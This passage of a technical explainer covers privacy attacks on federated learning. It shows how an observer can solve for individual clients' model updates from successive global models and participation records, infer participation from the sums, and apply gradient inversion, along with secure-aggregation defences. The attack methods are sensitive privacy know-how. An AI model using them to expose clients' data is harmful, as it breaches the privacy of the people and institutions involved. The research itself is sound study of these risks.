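# Model inversion in federated learning: recovering client models from successive global models, and preventing it

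## Federated learning and what each observer sees

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate clients, which can be phones or institutions such as hospitals. Each client trains a copy of the shared model on its own data and sends the result to a central server, which combines the results and sends out an improved model for the next round. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) named the method and introduced its standard algorithm. Google adopted it for the Gboard phone keyboard and Apple for "Hey Siri", according to the survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019).

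Federated learning is appealing because raw data never leaves the client. Clients still send information derived from that data, and much engineering goes into preventing the server from reading any one client's contribution. An observer who compares the shared model across rounds can sometimes get around that protection and work out what a single client sent. Whether this succeeds depends on which clients take part in each round and what the observer can see.

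### One round of federated averaging

The standard algorithm is federated averaging. In each round, the server picks some clients and sends them the current parameters of the shared model, called the global model. Each chosen client trains the model on its own data, usually by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters after every small batch of examples. A client with 600 examples that makes 20 passes in batches of 50 takes 240 such steps. Each client then uploads its trained parameters, and the server averages them into the next global model, giving more weight to clients with more data.

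The model a client holds after this training is its local model for the round. Write Gₜ for the global model at the start of round t, Lₖ for client k's local model, nₖ for the client's number of training examples and m for the total number of examples among that round's participants. Then

Gₜ₊₁ = Σ (nₖ / m) · Lₖ

where the sum runs only over the clients that took part. (Early versions of the McMahan paper summed over all clients, and an erratum corrects this.)

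In many systems, clients upload an update instead of the whole local model. The update is the local model minus the global model it started from, uₖ = Lₖ − Gₜ, as *DISAGG* (Mehmood, Tatsis et al., 2026) defines it. Anyone who knows Gₜ can add it to the update to get the local model, or subtract it from the local model to get the update, so hiding only one of the two from them protects neither.

Because the weights nₖ / m add up to one, the averaging rule also has a second form:

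Gₜ₊₁ − Gₜ = Σ (nₖ / m) · uₖ

Suppose a model has a single parameter, now at 10. One client with 100 examples trains it to 14, and another with 300 examples trains it to 12. The next global model is (100 × 14 + 300 × 12) / 400 = 12.5. The clients' updates were 4 and 2, and their weighted average, 2.5, is how far the global model moved. Anyone who has two consecutive global models can therefore subtract one from the other to get the round's average update, even without seeing any client's upload. Some variants of the algorithm process the average before applying it, so subtraction gives the processed average instead.

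A round's local model also differs from the client's optimal local model, the model it would get by training to completion on its own data alone. The local model starts from the global model and is trained for a limited number of steps, so it still carries much of what the other clients contributed in earlier rounds.

### Who takes part

The set of participating clients changes from round to round. McMahan and colleagues had the server draw a random fraction of the clients each round, since adding more brought diminishing returns beyond a certain point. Phones also typically train only while idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi, and Avent and colleagues expect 5% or more of the devices in a round to fail or drop out.

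According to the same survey, training on phones typically involves a population of a million to ten billion devices and runs for 500 to 10,000 rounds, with 50 to 5,000 devices joining each round. In the largest populations, a given phone will probably contribute to a training task at most once. But if an operator has only 10,000 enrolled devices and picks 100 of them in each of 1,000 rounds, each device contributes about ten times, and an observer gets about ten global models trained partly on that device's data.

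A federation of institutions usually has between 2 and 100 clients. They are almost always online, the server can address each by name, and each may join every round. If every hospital in such a federation takes part in every round, all the averages cover the same clients, but if one occasionally misses a round, some averages leave it out.

The participation matrix records which clients joined each round, in a table of zeros and ones with a row for each round and a column for each client. *Securing Secure Aggregation* (So, Ali and colleagues, 2021) uses this matrix to describe how an observer can combine the sums from several rounds and solve for individual clients' models.

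### Hiding single contributions with masks

In plain federated averaging, the server reads every client's update. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server compute only the sum of the clients' updates in a round. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known version. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts.

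As an example, suppose clients A, B and C have updates 5, 12 and 7. All arithmetic is modulo 100, meaning that only the remainder after division by 100 is kept. A and B agree on the mask 70, A and C on 41, and B and C on 93.

| Client | Update | With masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 + 70 + 41 = 116 | 16 |
| B | 12 | 12 − 70 + 93 = 35 | 35 |
| C | 7 | 7 − 41 − 93 = −127 | 73 |

The server adds 16, 35 and 73 to get 124, then keeps the remainder after dividing by 100, which is 24, or 5 + 12 + 7. The masks cancel because each is added once and subtracted once. The server can't infer anything about A's update from 16 alone, because the masks are drawn at random from 0 to 99, so every value in that range was equally likely.

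Real updates have millions of entries, which the clients round to whole numbers in a fixed range. Exchanging a full-length mask with every partner would use too much bandwidth, so each pair agrees on a short seed through a standard key exchange and expands it into a long mask with a pseudorandom generator. To get a weighted average, each client multiplies its update by its number of examples and sends that number as one more masked entry. The server divides the sum of the weighted updates by the total number of examples, and it learns that total without learning any client's count.

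If C agrees on its masks and then loses its connection, the server holds 16 + 35 = 51, which still contains the masks 41 and 93. To make these removable, each client splits its secret key into shares beforehand and distributes them among the others, so that a set number of survivors can rebuild C's masks. The server then subtracts the masks, and 51 − 134 leaves 17 modulo 100, the sum of A's and B's values. But if C was only slow and its message of 73 now arrives, the server can remove the masks from that too and recover C's value, 7. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore have each client add a second mask known only to itself and distribute shares of that as well. For any given client, an honest survivor gives the server a share of the key if the client dropped out or a share of the private mask if it stayed, but never both.

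This protocol slows down mainly when clients drop out. In the original benchmarks, with 1,000 clients and 100,000 entries per update, the server needed about 5 seconds of computation when nobody dropped out and nearly 7 minutes when 30% did. Later protocols reduce such overhead. *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025) proposes a single setup in place of fresh seed agreements every round. Mehmood and colleagues assign the summation to a small committee of clients. In both, the server still obtains the sum, which it needs to form the next global model, so comparing successive rounds is as easy or as hard as before.

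### What each observer holds after many rounds

*Immersion and Invariance-based Coding for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (Hayati, Murguia and van de Wouw, 2024) distinguishes insiders, such as the server and the clients, from outsiders, such as eavesdroppers and users of the finished model. Most privacy analyses assume honest-but-curious insiders, who follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from what they see. The table assumes that the system uses secure aggregation.

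| Observer | Global models | Updates | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest-but-curious server | All of them | One sum per round | A list for every round |
| Server that departs from the protocol | All of them | One sum per round, plus whatever its interference exposes | A list it can partly dictate |
| Client | Those of the rounds it joined | Its own | Its own rounds, and possibly the other participants in them |
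| Eavesdropper | Those it intercepts in readable form | Masked uploads | The senders it can identify |

Without secure aggregation, both kinds of server also hold every client's update from every round, and there is nothing left to reconstruct.

The honest-but-curious server is the first observer to worry about because it has a complete record of every round except for the individual updates. It knows who took part because it cannot remove the right masks without knowing which clients stayed in the round. Its ability to recognize the same client in rounds 3 and 40 depends on the deployment. Phone systems can work without lasting client identifiers, and McMahan and colleagues pointed out that averaging does not require the server to know where an update came from. In a group of named hospitals, the server can easily recognize each client across rounds.

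A server that departs from the protocol can isolate a client's update more quickly than by comparing rounds. It can simulate 99 of the 100 clients in a sum, then subtract their updates to get the real client's. Bonawitz and colleagues counter this by having clients register their keys in a public directory, so that the server cannot impersonate them. A registered key is also a lasting identifier, which makes the participation matrix easier to fill in. The server could still tell some clients that C has dropped out and others that C is present, and so collect both kinds of share. An extra round, in which clients sign the list of survivors and check one another's signatures, prevents this. Clients must still trust the server's choice of participants. Avent and colleagues warn that it could favour devices it has already compromised, and knowing their updates weakens the protection of everyone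 else in the sum. Clients also have limited means of checking what a server does, and *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) lists verifying privacy guarantees on the server side among the open problems of production systems.

A client's view depends almost entirely on the setting. A phone that joins once sees one global model during training, while a hospital that joins every round sees the whole series, as the server does. If the hospital knows the averaging weights, it can subtract its own contribution from each round's average, and with only two hospitals this leaves the other one's update. Bonawitz and colleagues prove that clients who pool what they received during the masking protocol learn nothing about other clients' updates. Their proof covers the protocol's messages but not the next global model, which arrives afterwards and contains the sum of the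 updates. The protocol also tells each client that hasn't dropped out which clients remain.

An eavesdropper reads messages between clients and the server without altering them. The masking protocol assumes that these channels are private, in which case an eavesdropper sees at most that a device is exchanging data with the server. If the channels are not private, the server's broadcasts are the most valuable messages to intercept. Every participant in a round receives the same global model, so tapping the connection of a single client that joins every round yields the complete series of global models. An eavesdropper who could read all the traffic could learn whatever an honest-but-curious server could, because the server computes the sum from the messages it receives and has no secret of its own.

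Engineers at the operating company may also see intermediate global models, depending on what the operator releases to them. Someone who only uses the finished product has just the final global model, with no earlier ones to compare it with.

### Two senses of "model inversion"

In most of the literature, model inversion means recovering training data from a trained model. Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues use the term this way in *Inverting Gradients*, for recovering training images from a trained network's parameters. An observer who starts from a series of global models first recovers a client's local model or the equivalent update. "Client-model reconstruction" is the clearer name for this step. The observer may then recover data from the result, and So and colleagues use "model inversion" only for this later step.

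The usual tool for the later step is gradient inversion, which recovers training examples from an update. In the simplest case, a client takes one training step, and its update is the gradient (the direction in which the parameters should move to reduce the error on its data) times a known step size. The attacker has the global model, so it can compute the gradient that any guessed image would produce. It compares this gradient with the observed one, changes the image to bring the two closer, and repeats. Geiping and colleagues repeated this up to 24,000 times. They matched the gradient's direction but not its length, and added a penalty that favours smooth images.

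This method recovered recognisable photographs from the gradients of a trained 152-layer network. The amount leaked varied greatly between images: two photographs of fish revealed much of their content, while one of a black swan revealed almost nothing. When the attackers had only a gradient averaged over 100 images, they could still recover several of them. For networks with only fully connected layers, attackers don't need to search for the input, because they can calculate it algebraically from the gradient of a single example, except in a degenerate case.

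Averaging over many examples makes the attacker's work harder, and a sum over hundreds of clients mixes far more examples than one client's update does. Client-model reconstruction matters mainly because it undoes the mixing across clients.

Text can be easier to expose than images. In a common design for predicting the next word, some parameters change only if a particular word occurs in the client's data. The non-zero entries of one client's update therefore show which words its owner recently typed. With secure aggregation, the server learns only that someone in the group typed a given word. But a reconstructed update comes with its column in the participation matrix, which links the word to a particular client, and to a person if the operator knows whose device it is.

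Companies have a further reason for concern. Avent and colleagues note that a model's developer may want to keep others from inspecting or stealing it. A firm that joins a federation with its competitors has a similar interest in protecting its local models, because they reflect what it learned from data its competitors lack and it agreed to share only the average.

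## Solving for client models when participation is known

With secure aggregation, an honest-but-curious server gets the sum of the clients' updates each round and a list of the clients included. If each client's update stays nearly constant for long enough, and the combination of clients changes between rounds in a suitable pattern, the server can treat the sums as linear equations and solve for the individual updates. This attack, which So and colleagues posted in 2021 and published at the AAAI conference in 2023, requires no extra access.

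### From global models to equations

Suppose first that all clients count equally. A round moves the global model by the average of the participants' updates, so multiplying that move by the number of participants, Kₜ, gives the sum of their updates:

sₜ = Kₜ · (Gₜ₊₁ − Gₜ) = Σ uₖ

An update has one entry for each model parameter, and entries for different parameters are never combined, so an example can use a single parameter. Suppose clients A, B and C have the updates 0.30, −0.10 and 0.50 in every round, and two of them take part at a time.

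| Round | Participants | Sum of updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | 0.20 |
| 2 | B, C | 0.40 |
| 3 | A, C | 0.80 |

The three sums add up to 1.40 and include each client's update twice, so the three updates total 0.70. Only B and C took part in round 2, and their updates sum to 0.40, so A's update is 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30. Similarly, B's update is 0.70 − 0.80 = −0.10, and C's is 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50.

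For larger systems, let P be the participation matrix for T rounds and N clients. Let U be a table with one client's update in each row, and S a table with one round's sum in each row. Then

S = PU + Z

The term Z is there because real updates change. Drift is the change in one client's update from one round to the next, and each row of Z adds up the drift that the round's participants have accumulated since the start of the period. So and colleagues estimate U by least squares, which finds the updates that reproduce the observed sums with the smallest total squared discrepancy:

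Û = (PᵀP)⁻¹PᵀS

Here Pᵀ is the transpose of P. PᵀP is invertible only if P has full column rank, meaning that no client's column is a linear combination of the others, which requires at least N rounds. The server computes (PᵀP)⁻¹Pᵀ once and applies it to every parameter, so the arithmetic in this step grows in proportion to the number of parameters, but the number of rounds needed stays the same.

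Weighting clients by the size of their datasets doesn't stop the attack. The unknowns become nₖuₖ, each client's update times its number of examples. In the protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues, the server also learns the total number of examples in each round, and these totals satisfy the same equations. If A and B together have 400 examples, B and C 500, and A and C 300, then A has 100, B has 300 and C has 200. These counts don't drift unless a client's dataset grows or shrinks, so the server can solve for them exactly and divide them out.

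### Which clients the server can isolate

With constant updates, the server can recover client k's update if and only if the vector with a one in position k and zeros elsewhere lies in the row space of P, which contains every vector made by scaling P's rows and adding them. In the example, the rows are (1,1,0), (0,1,1) and (1,0,1). Adding the first and third, subtracting the second and halving the result gives (1,0,0), and the same steps applied to the sums give A's update.

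An example with four clients and the rounds {A,B}, {B,C}, {C,D} and {D,A} shows why the condition is also necessary. Raising the updates of A and C by any amount and lowering those of B and D by the same amount leaves every sum unchanged. The sums are therefore compatible with any value for A, and no calculation on them, linear or otherwise, can identify the true one. Whenever client k's vector lies outside the row space, a similar adjustment changes uₖ without changing any of the sums. In this example, no client's update can be recovered, even though the rounds overlap heavily and there are as many rounds as clients. A fifth round with {A,C} would make all four updates recoverable, because the adjustment would change that round's sum.

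Outside knowledge has the same effect as an extra round. If A reveals its update to the server, the server can subtract it from the sum for {A,B} to get B's update, then use B's to get C's and C's to get D's.

If every client takes part in every round, all the rows of P are identical and the server can recover only the sum of the updates. With A, B and C always present, it receives 0.70 each time, which fits updates of 0.30, −0.10 and 0.50 as well as 0.10, 0.10 and 0.50. But a single absence can be enough to expose a client. If C misses a round, the sum falls from 0.70 to 0.20, and the difference of 0.50 is C's update. The server can still recover only the sum of A's and B's updates, 0.20. In a federation of hospitals that normally all take part, the hospital at risk of exposure is therefore the one that goes offline for maintenance.

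So and colleagues measure exposure by the smallest number of clients that appear in any non-zero combination of the rows. A value of 1 means that the server can isolate a client's update, but it doesn't show which client's or how many others are exposed. A value of 2 can also understate exposure. If the server can at best compute 100 times A's update plus B's, dividing by 100 gives A's update almost exactly, even though A fails the row-space condition.

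### How drift turns into error

If A's update in the example with three pairs drifts to 0.34 by round 3, that round's sum becomes 0.84 and the estimated total becomes 0.72.

| Client | True update | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30, then 0.34 | 0.32 |
| B | −0.10 | −0.12 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.52 |

B and C never changed, but the server's estimates for them are now wrong too, and B's is off by a fifth. The three equations here always have an exact solution for the three unknowns, so the server can't detect the error from them. If all three clients take part in a fourth round while A is still at 0.34, the sum will be 0.74 instead of the predicted 0.72. The server can then tell that a client has changed, but not which one.

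In general, the error in the estimates is (PᵀP)⁻¹PᵀZ. For a single parameter, if the entries of Z have covariance matrix Σ, the errors have covariance

(PᵀP)⁻¹PᵀΣP(PᵀP)⁻¹

When the disturbances in different rounds are uncorrelated and share the same variance σ², the covariance matrix simplifies to σ²(PᵀP)⁻¹, whose diagonal entries are the variances for each client. For the three pairs, each variance is 0.75σ², while isolating C by subtracting one round from another gives a variance of 2σ².

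The simple version describes real drift poorly. Training tends to push updates in a consistent direction, which biases the estimates as well as scattering them, and the covariance measures only the scatter. Drift also accumulates, so later rounds usually disturb the solution more than early ones. σ² grows with the number of participants too. If each participant's accumulated drift is independent with variance τ², the sum over K participants has variance Kτ².

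Suppose 50 hospitals take part in one round and 49 in the next. Subtracting the second round's total from the first leaves the absent hospital's update plus the drift of the other 49. If their drifts are independent and of similar size, the error is about √49, or 7, times one hospital's drift. If they all drift in the same direction, as they may when the global model moves, the error is 49 times one hospital's drift. Subtraction works well only when each hospital's drift is a small fraction of its update.

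The server can average out some of the error by using more rounds than there are clients. If 8 of 40 clients are chosen at random each round and the disturbances are independent, the error variance over T rounds is roughly 48τ²/T once T is much larger than 40. With 400 rounds, the variance is about τ²/8. But updates can drift further over 400 rounds than over 40, so τ² also rises and can cancel the gain.

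### Random selection usually exposes everyone

Operators commonly choose clients at random. After N rounds, this gives P full rank with high probability, as So et al. prove. If updates are constant, the server can then recover every client's model. The theorem covers two ways of choosing clients and assumes that all clients are equally likely to be available.

In the first, the server picks exactly K of the N clients, every set of K being equally likely. Provided K and N − K are both at least some fixed fraction c of N, the probability of full rank is at least

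1 − 2e^(−c′N)

where c′ is a positive constant that depends on c. The bound comes from Tran (2020), in *The smallest singular value of random combinatorial matrices*, who proved it for matrices with ones in exactly half the positions of each row and noted that it extends to other fixed proportions. Without a value for c′, the formula shows that the risk of failure shrinks exponentially but gives no figure for a particular federation.

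The other way of choosing is more informative for small numbers. Each client takes part independently with probability q = K/N, where q is fixed and below one half. The probability that P falls short of full rank is then at most

2N(1 − q)ᴺ + (1 + o(1)) · N(N − 1)(q² + (1 − q)²)ᴺ

where o(1) stands for a correction that vanishes as N grows. This follows from Jain, Sah and Sawhney (2020), in *Singularity of discrete random matrices*, who showed that such matrices fail almost only for obvious reasons. The first term covers a round with no participants or a client who never takes part. The second covers two rounds with the same participants or two clients with identical attendance. For 40 clients and q = 0.2, the terms come to about 0.011 and 0.0003 if one ignores the correction, so the server would have full rank about 99 times in 100. Even the failures offer little protection, since a client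 who never takes part has no update to hide and its absence doesn't shield anyone else.

Availability is rarely equal in practice, and the theorem doesn't cover clients who tend to join together. For unequal availability, So and colleagues simulated 120 clients with dropout probabilities from 10% to 50%, choosing 12 of the available ones per round. Their exposure measure still fell to 1 after almost 120 rounds. The server cannot separate clients who always appear together, because their columns are identical, and the same authors base their defence on this.

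P can have full rank even when K is much smaller than a fixed fraction of N. This matters for phones, where an operator may choose 100 devices out of many thousands. Li, Litvak and Yu (2026), in *An upper bound on the smallest singular value of dense random combinatorial matrices*, cite a sharp threshold at the natural logarithm of N. If K is clearly below it, some client almost certainly never takes part in N rounds. If both K and N − K are clearly above it, P almost certainly has full rank. For 10,000 devices the logarithm is about 9, so choosing 100 per round is well above the threshold.

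Large phone populations are usually protected because training runs for fewer rounds than there are devices. An operator that runs 1,000 rounds with 10,000 devices gives the server 1,000 equations in 10,000 unknowns. A client could still be exposed if two rounds differed by that client alone, but random selection makes this extremely unlikely. A federation of 30 institutions, however, can reach 30 rounds early in training.

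Full rank also doesn't guarantee an accurate answer. Li and colleagues proved that when K is a fixed fraction of N, the smallest singular value of a square participation matrix is typically of order 1/√N. This value is the smallest factor by which the matrix scales any vector, so inverting the matrix can magnify drift by a factor of order √N in the worst case. The condition number, which bounds how much a relative error in the sums can grow in the solution, is of order N^(3/2). That is about 250 for 40 clients and 32,000 for 1,000 clients, up to a constant factor. Most disturbances grow less than this, but a server that stops after exactly N rounds has little protection from the worst cases.

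### The experiment with 40 clients

So and colleagues tested the attack on a simulated federation of 40 clients, with 8 chosen at random each round. The clients trained LeNet, a small early convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The data were heavily skewed because each client's private images came from one class. The researchers set aside 200 images for all clients to share, sorted the rest by class and divided them among the clients.

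The server took the differences between successive global models over the 40 rounds starting at round 1,460 and solved for the clients' updates by least squares. To compare the results with the true updates from round 1,460, the researchers divided the squared length of each client's error by the squared length of its true update. Guessing zero for every client would score 1. The mean over the 40 clients was 0.0067, which corresponds to an error about 8% as long as the true update.

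For comparison, the test was repeated with clients who always took part in fixed pairs. The server could then find only each pair's sum and had to attribute half of it to each member, which gave a mean error of 0.78. Knowing a pair's approximate combined update is therefore a poor substitute for knowing each client's own update, at least when their data differ this much.

The researchers then applied the gradient inversion method of Geiping and colleagues to the recovered updates. The resulting images were much closer to the originals when clients were selected at random than when they took part in fixed groups of two or four, judged by eye and by two standard measures of image similarity. This links the algebra to an actual loss of private data, but the paper presents the images as a qualitative comparison, and the 0.0067 figure is the firmer result.

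An earlier version of the paper used a different test, which is weaker evidence of recovery even though its result looks more impressive. So and colleagues trained a network of about 1.7 million parameters on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, which they shuffled and split evenly among 40 clients. Using rounds 260 to 300, they reported a mean error of 0.0017. But they measured the error on whole local models, which consist mostly of the global model that the server already has. If a model has length 100 and a client's update has length 2, a server that guesses the global model gets an error of 0.0004 without recovering any of the update. The later version avoids this problem by measuring the error on updates.

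### What the result depended on

The CIFAR-10 test had 40 rounds and 40 clients, so the matrix P was square and the server had no extra equations to average out drift. If the disturbances were independent, the average error of such a solution is at least as large as the accumulated drift. An error of 8% therefore implies that the clients' updates changed by at most about 8% over the period, and probably by much less.

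Several features of the test helped keep drift that low. By round 1,460 the global model had nearly stopped moving, so clients started each round from almost the same place. For LeNet on CIFAR-10, So and colleagues had clients make one full pass over their data per round, so the same images shaped each update in a different order. They also cut the learning rate to 40% of its value after 400 rounds and again after 800, which reduces how far the global model moves between rounds. The skewed data probably helped too. A client with mostly one class keeps pulling the global model towards that class, so its update stays large even after the average has settled. The same drift is then a smaller fraction of the update.

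The attack requires a model that has levelled off, which can happen at low accuracy. In a run with 120 clients and similarly skewed data, LeNet reached only 45% accuracy under random selection. Low accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that a model is still changing quickly enough to protect its clients.

Recovering client models is harder for the server early in training, because the global model changes quickly and each client's update changes with it. The error at round 50 or round 200 is unknown, because So and colleagues tested only late rounds. Fresh data would have a similar effect. A phone keyboard collects new text every day, so its update would change even if the global model stayed the same.

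A server that departs from the protocol can create the stability it needs by sending out the same global model for several rounds, as So and colleagues mention. Clients would then start from the same point each time, and their updates would vary only with batch order, other randomness in training and changes in their data. A client chosen twice could detect this by comparing the models it received, if its software kept a copy.

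The size of the network limits the attack less than the number of clients does, since the server solves the same equations for each parameter. Size could still matter if larger networks drift more, or if gradient inversion fails on them. So and colleagues also trained VGG-11, a larger image network, but only to compare accuracy under different ways of selecting clients. The test needed updates to stay nearly constant for 40 rounds, and with 1,000 clients they would have to stay nearly constant for at least 1,000 rounds.

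Later publications mostly repeat the finding without testing it again. *Privacy Preserving Federated Learning in Medical Imaging with Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) reports that a server can reconstruct all clients' models after enough rounds, but omits the condition that the models must hardly change. Hayati and colleagues also omit it when they state that a server can recover local models from several global models. The survey *The Federation Strikes Back* (2024) more carefully states that reconstruction "may" be possible and that it relies on participation information. *On Multi-Round Privacy in Federated Learning*, a follow-up poster, illustrates the attack with the same three pairs of clients and keeps the condition that the models must hardly change.

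Other researchers have built on the equations. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) uses the same participation matrix, with updates weighted by dataset size, to infer properties of a particular client's data. *Gradient Disaggregation* (2021) also recovers individual updates from sums over many rounds, which supports the principle. The algebra is certain, but the 8% figure comes from one group and one setting, and no independent rerun of the 40-client experiment, successful or not, appears to have been published.

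### Could an outsider do the same?

So and colleagues had the server run the attack and did not test an outsider who sees only the broadcast global models. In principle, such an observer could get the same result, because when clients are weighted equally, the sums can be calculated from the successive global models and the number of participants.

The outsider needs to intercept readable copies of the global models from before and after each round it uses. If the server processes the average before applying it, for instance by mixing in earlier rounds, the outsider also has to know how and undo it. The server doesn't have this problem because it has the original sums. If clients are weighted by dataset size, the outsider has to know these sizes, because it doesn't receive the total number of examples in each round. Institutions may publish their dataset sizes, but this information isn't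 published for phones.

The participation matrix is usually the hardest thing to obtain. An eavesdropper on the network may see which devices exchange data with the server, but a device can receive the global model and then drop out. Some newer protocols, such as the one in *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), select clients using a public source of randomness. Anyone who also knows the list of clients and the selection rule could work out who was chosen, though not who finished the round. *Gradient Disaggregation* derives participation from the sums, using records of how often each client took part.

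Mistakes about which clients participated can cause larger errors than drift. Suppose an outsider observes the three pairs with constant updates but wrongly believes that B also took part in round 3. The outsider multiplies that round's average of 0.40 by 3 instead of 2 and gets 1.20. The equations still have an exact solution, but it gives A as 0.80, B as −0.60 and C as 1.00. All three estimates are off by 0.50, which is 25 times the error that A's drift caused.

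A client that takes part in every round is better placed than an eavesdropper to recover other clients' models, because it has every global model and may know which other clients are participating. It can also subtract its own update exactly, including drift, which leaves one fewer client to solve for. In a small federation, a curious client may therefore be able to do nearly everything the server can.

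## Reconstructing who took part from the sums themselves

So and colleagues gave their server the participation matrix, but an observer who isn't given it can sometimes work it out from the sums of updates. *Gradient Disaggregation* (ICML 2021) introduced a method that does this with the help of a periodic count of how often each client trained. Once the observer has the matrix, it can solve for the updates by least squares, as a server given the matrix would.

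### When a server lacks the list

Most servers know who took part in each round because they pick the clients and, as *FedPoP* (2025) describes, pass public keys and encrypted key shares between them. According to *AnoFel* (2023), existing frameworks for private federated learning either don't support anonymous clients or have security problems.

However, a server with a list of participants for every round may still be unable to match participants across rounds. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019) describes a system in which phones take part anonymously. Each phone proves that it is a genuine device running a genuine app, but it doesn't log in as a user. The server can therefore count the ones in each row of the participation matrix, but can't assign them to columns.

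*Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* (Talwar, Jina and colleagues at Apple, 2023) proposes a design that hides even more. Each device decides at random whether to contribute. If it does, it splits its contribution between two or more servers, which must not collude, and sends the parts through a service that hides the sender. The servers learn the sum over a random subset of devices without learning whether any particular device was in it.

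### What the sums reveal about attendance

If each client's update stays constant, the table of sums S equals the participation matrix P times the table of updates U. The observer has only S and must factor it into P, which contains only zeros and ones, and U, which contains real numbers. This problem is called binary matrix factorisation.

Each column of S holds the sums for one parameter over all the rounds. It is a linear combination of P's columns, with each client's column weighted by that client's update for the parameter. Every column of S therefore lies in the column space of P, the set of all linear combinations of P's columns. If no client's update is a linear combination of the others', which is almost certain when the model has far more parameters than there are clients, S and P have the same column space. The observer can then compute this space from S and knows that it contains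 every client's attendance column.

If a linear relation between rounds holds for the sums in every parameter, it must also hold for each client's attendance. Suppose four clients take part two at a time.

| Round | Participants (unknown to the observer) |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B |
| 2 | A, C |
| 3 | C, D |
| 4 | A, D |
| 5 | B, D |
| 6 | B, C |

Rounds 1 and 3 together include every client once. So do rounds 2 and 5, and rounds 4 and 6. The sums therefore satisfy

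s₁ + s₃ = s₂ + s₅ = s₄ + s₆

The observer can find these equalities without knowing why they hold. The same equalities must hold for a client's attendance, written as p₁ to p₆, where 1 means present and 0 means absent.

Six rounds allow 64 attendance patterns, but only ten satisfy the equalities: the true patterns of A, B, C and D, their four exact opposites, the pattern of a client who is always present, and the pattern of one who never takes part. The opposites satisfy the equalities whenever every round has the same number of participants, because P's columns then add up to the same number in every row. The column space therefore contains the all-ones vector, and also the all-ones vector minus any client's column. Even if the observer could pick out the four true patterns, it wouldn't know which one was A's.

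With T rounds and N clients, there are only T − N independent relations, so the observer needs more rounds than clients. The three pairs of clients in the previous section gave three sums for three clients, which leaves no relations, so no participation pattern can be ruled out. Similarly, the 40 rounds that So and colleagues used for 40 clients were enough for a server with a list of participants, but an observer without the list could learn nothing from them about who took part.

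Finding the patterns is also computationally hard. Even a single relation can amount to the subset-sum problem, which is to choose numbers from a list that add up to a target. This problem is NP-complete, and no known method solves every large case efficiently. For 200 rounds there are about 10⁶⁰ patterns per client, far too many to try one by one.

### Narrowing the search with device counts

Operators of federated systems collect device analytics, which are logs about training on the devices. The system in *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* records how often and how long training ran, among other things. *Gradient Disaggregation* uses such logs as side information. Suppose each client in the example reports, every two rounds, how many times it trained.

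| Client | Rounds 1–2 | Rounds 3–4 | Rounds 5–6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 2 | 1 |

A's counts show that it attended rounds 1 and 2, missed rounds 5 and 6, and attended either round 3 or round 4. Its attendance in rounds 2 and 5 therefore adds up to 1, so its attendance in rounds 1 and 3 must also add up to 1. Since A attended round 1, it missed round 3 and attended round 4. The same reasoning shows that B attended round 1 rather than round 2, and D attended round 5 rather than round 6.

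C's attendance is harder to recover because C trained exactly once in each period, and the opposite pattern would give the same counts. Both patterns also satisfy the equalities. But if the observer knows that each round had two participants, it can subtract the attendance of A, B and D from each round's total, which leaves C in rounds 2, 3 and 6. The counts also let the observer match each pattern to a particular client, which the sums alone can't do.

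For client k, the counts add the constraint

Cₖpₖ = cₖ

where pₖ is the client's attendance column, each row of Cₖ marks the rounds of one reporting period, and cₖ lists the counts. If a client trains once in every ten rounds and reports that often, 200 rounds leave 10²⁰ patterns instead of 10⁶⁰. A single report of 20 appearances in 200 rounds leaves about 10²⁷, so coarser counts make the search larger. Higher participation, up to half of all rounds, has a much bigger effect. A client that trains five times in every ten rounds leaves about 10⁴⁸ patterns, even with a report every ten rounds. The relations between the sums have to eliminate the rest.

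These counts are the method's most demanding requirement. According to *Towards Federated Learning at Scale*, the logs contain no personally identifiable information, and the operator views them as combined figures on dashboards. The observer needs a separate series of counts for each device, so a dashboard showing that phones trained 40,000 times on Tuesday would not help. Some telemetry also omits participation. In the system that *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (2021) describes, devices report how many data records they hold, which could help an observer work out the averaging weights but not which devices took part.

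A device can be exposed even if it never reports its owner's name. If it trains anonymously but sends its training counts under a fixed random identifier, the observer can link its updates to that identifier. An operator whose training protocol hides which devices took part can therefore still reveal this through a separate logging system.

### From noisy sums to client updates

In practice, updates change from round to round, so no relation holds exactly. To find approximate relations, the observer applies singular value decomposition, which splits the table of sums into separate patterns across the rounds and measures the strength of each. With N clients and constant updates, at most N patterns have nonzero strength. Changes in the updates add some strength to the remaining T − N. The observer keeps the N strongest patterns and treats the rest as noise, a step known as truncation. The T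 − N discarded patterns serve as the approximate relations.

The reconstruction works as long as the clients' patterns are stronger than the noise. Clients with very different data are easier to tell apart than clients with nearly identical updates, because replacing one client with a similar one barely changes the sums.

Next, the observer looks for the attendance column that comes closest to satisfying the relations. If R is the matrix of relations, it solves

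minimise ‖Rpₖ‖² subject to Cₖpₖ = cₖ

with every entry of pₖ equal to 0 or 1. This is an integer program, an optimisation problem whose unknowns must be whole numbers, and standard software can often solve such problems without trying every possibility. Each client has its own program, so many computers can work on them at once. The observer then assembles the columns into P and solves for U by least squares.

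Because attendance can only be 0 or 1, the true attendance column often still fits best when the updates change slightly, and the observer recovers it exactly. The observer is then in the same position as a server with an attendance list, and only drift limits the accuracy of the updates it calculates. If the updates change more, a wrong column can fit better, and the mistake can distort the estimates for several clients.

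### Tests with synthetic and trained updates

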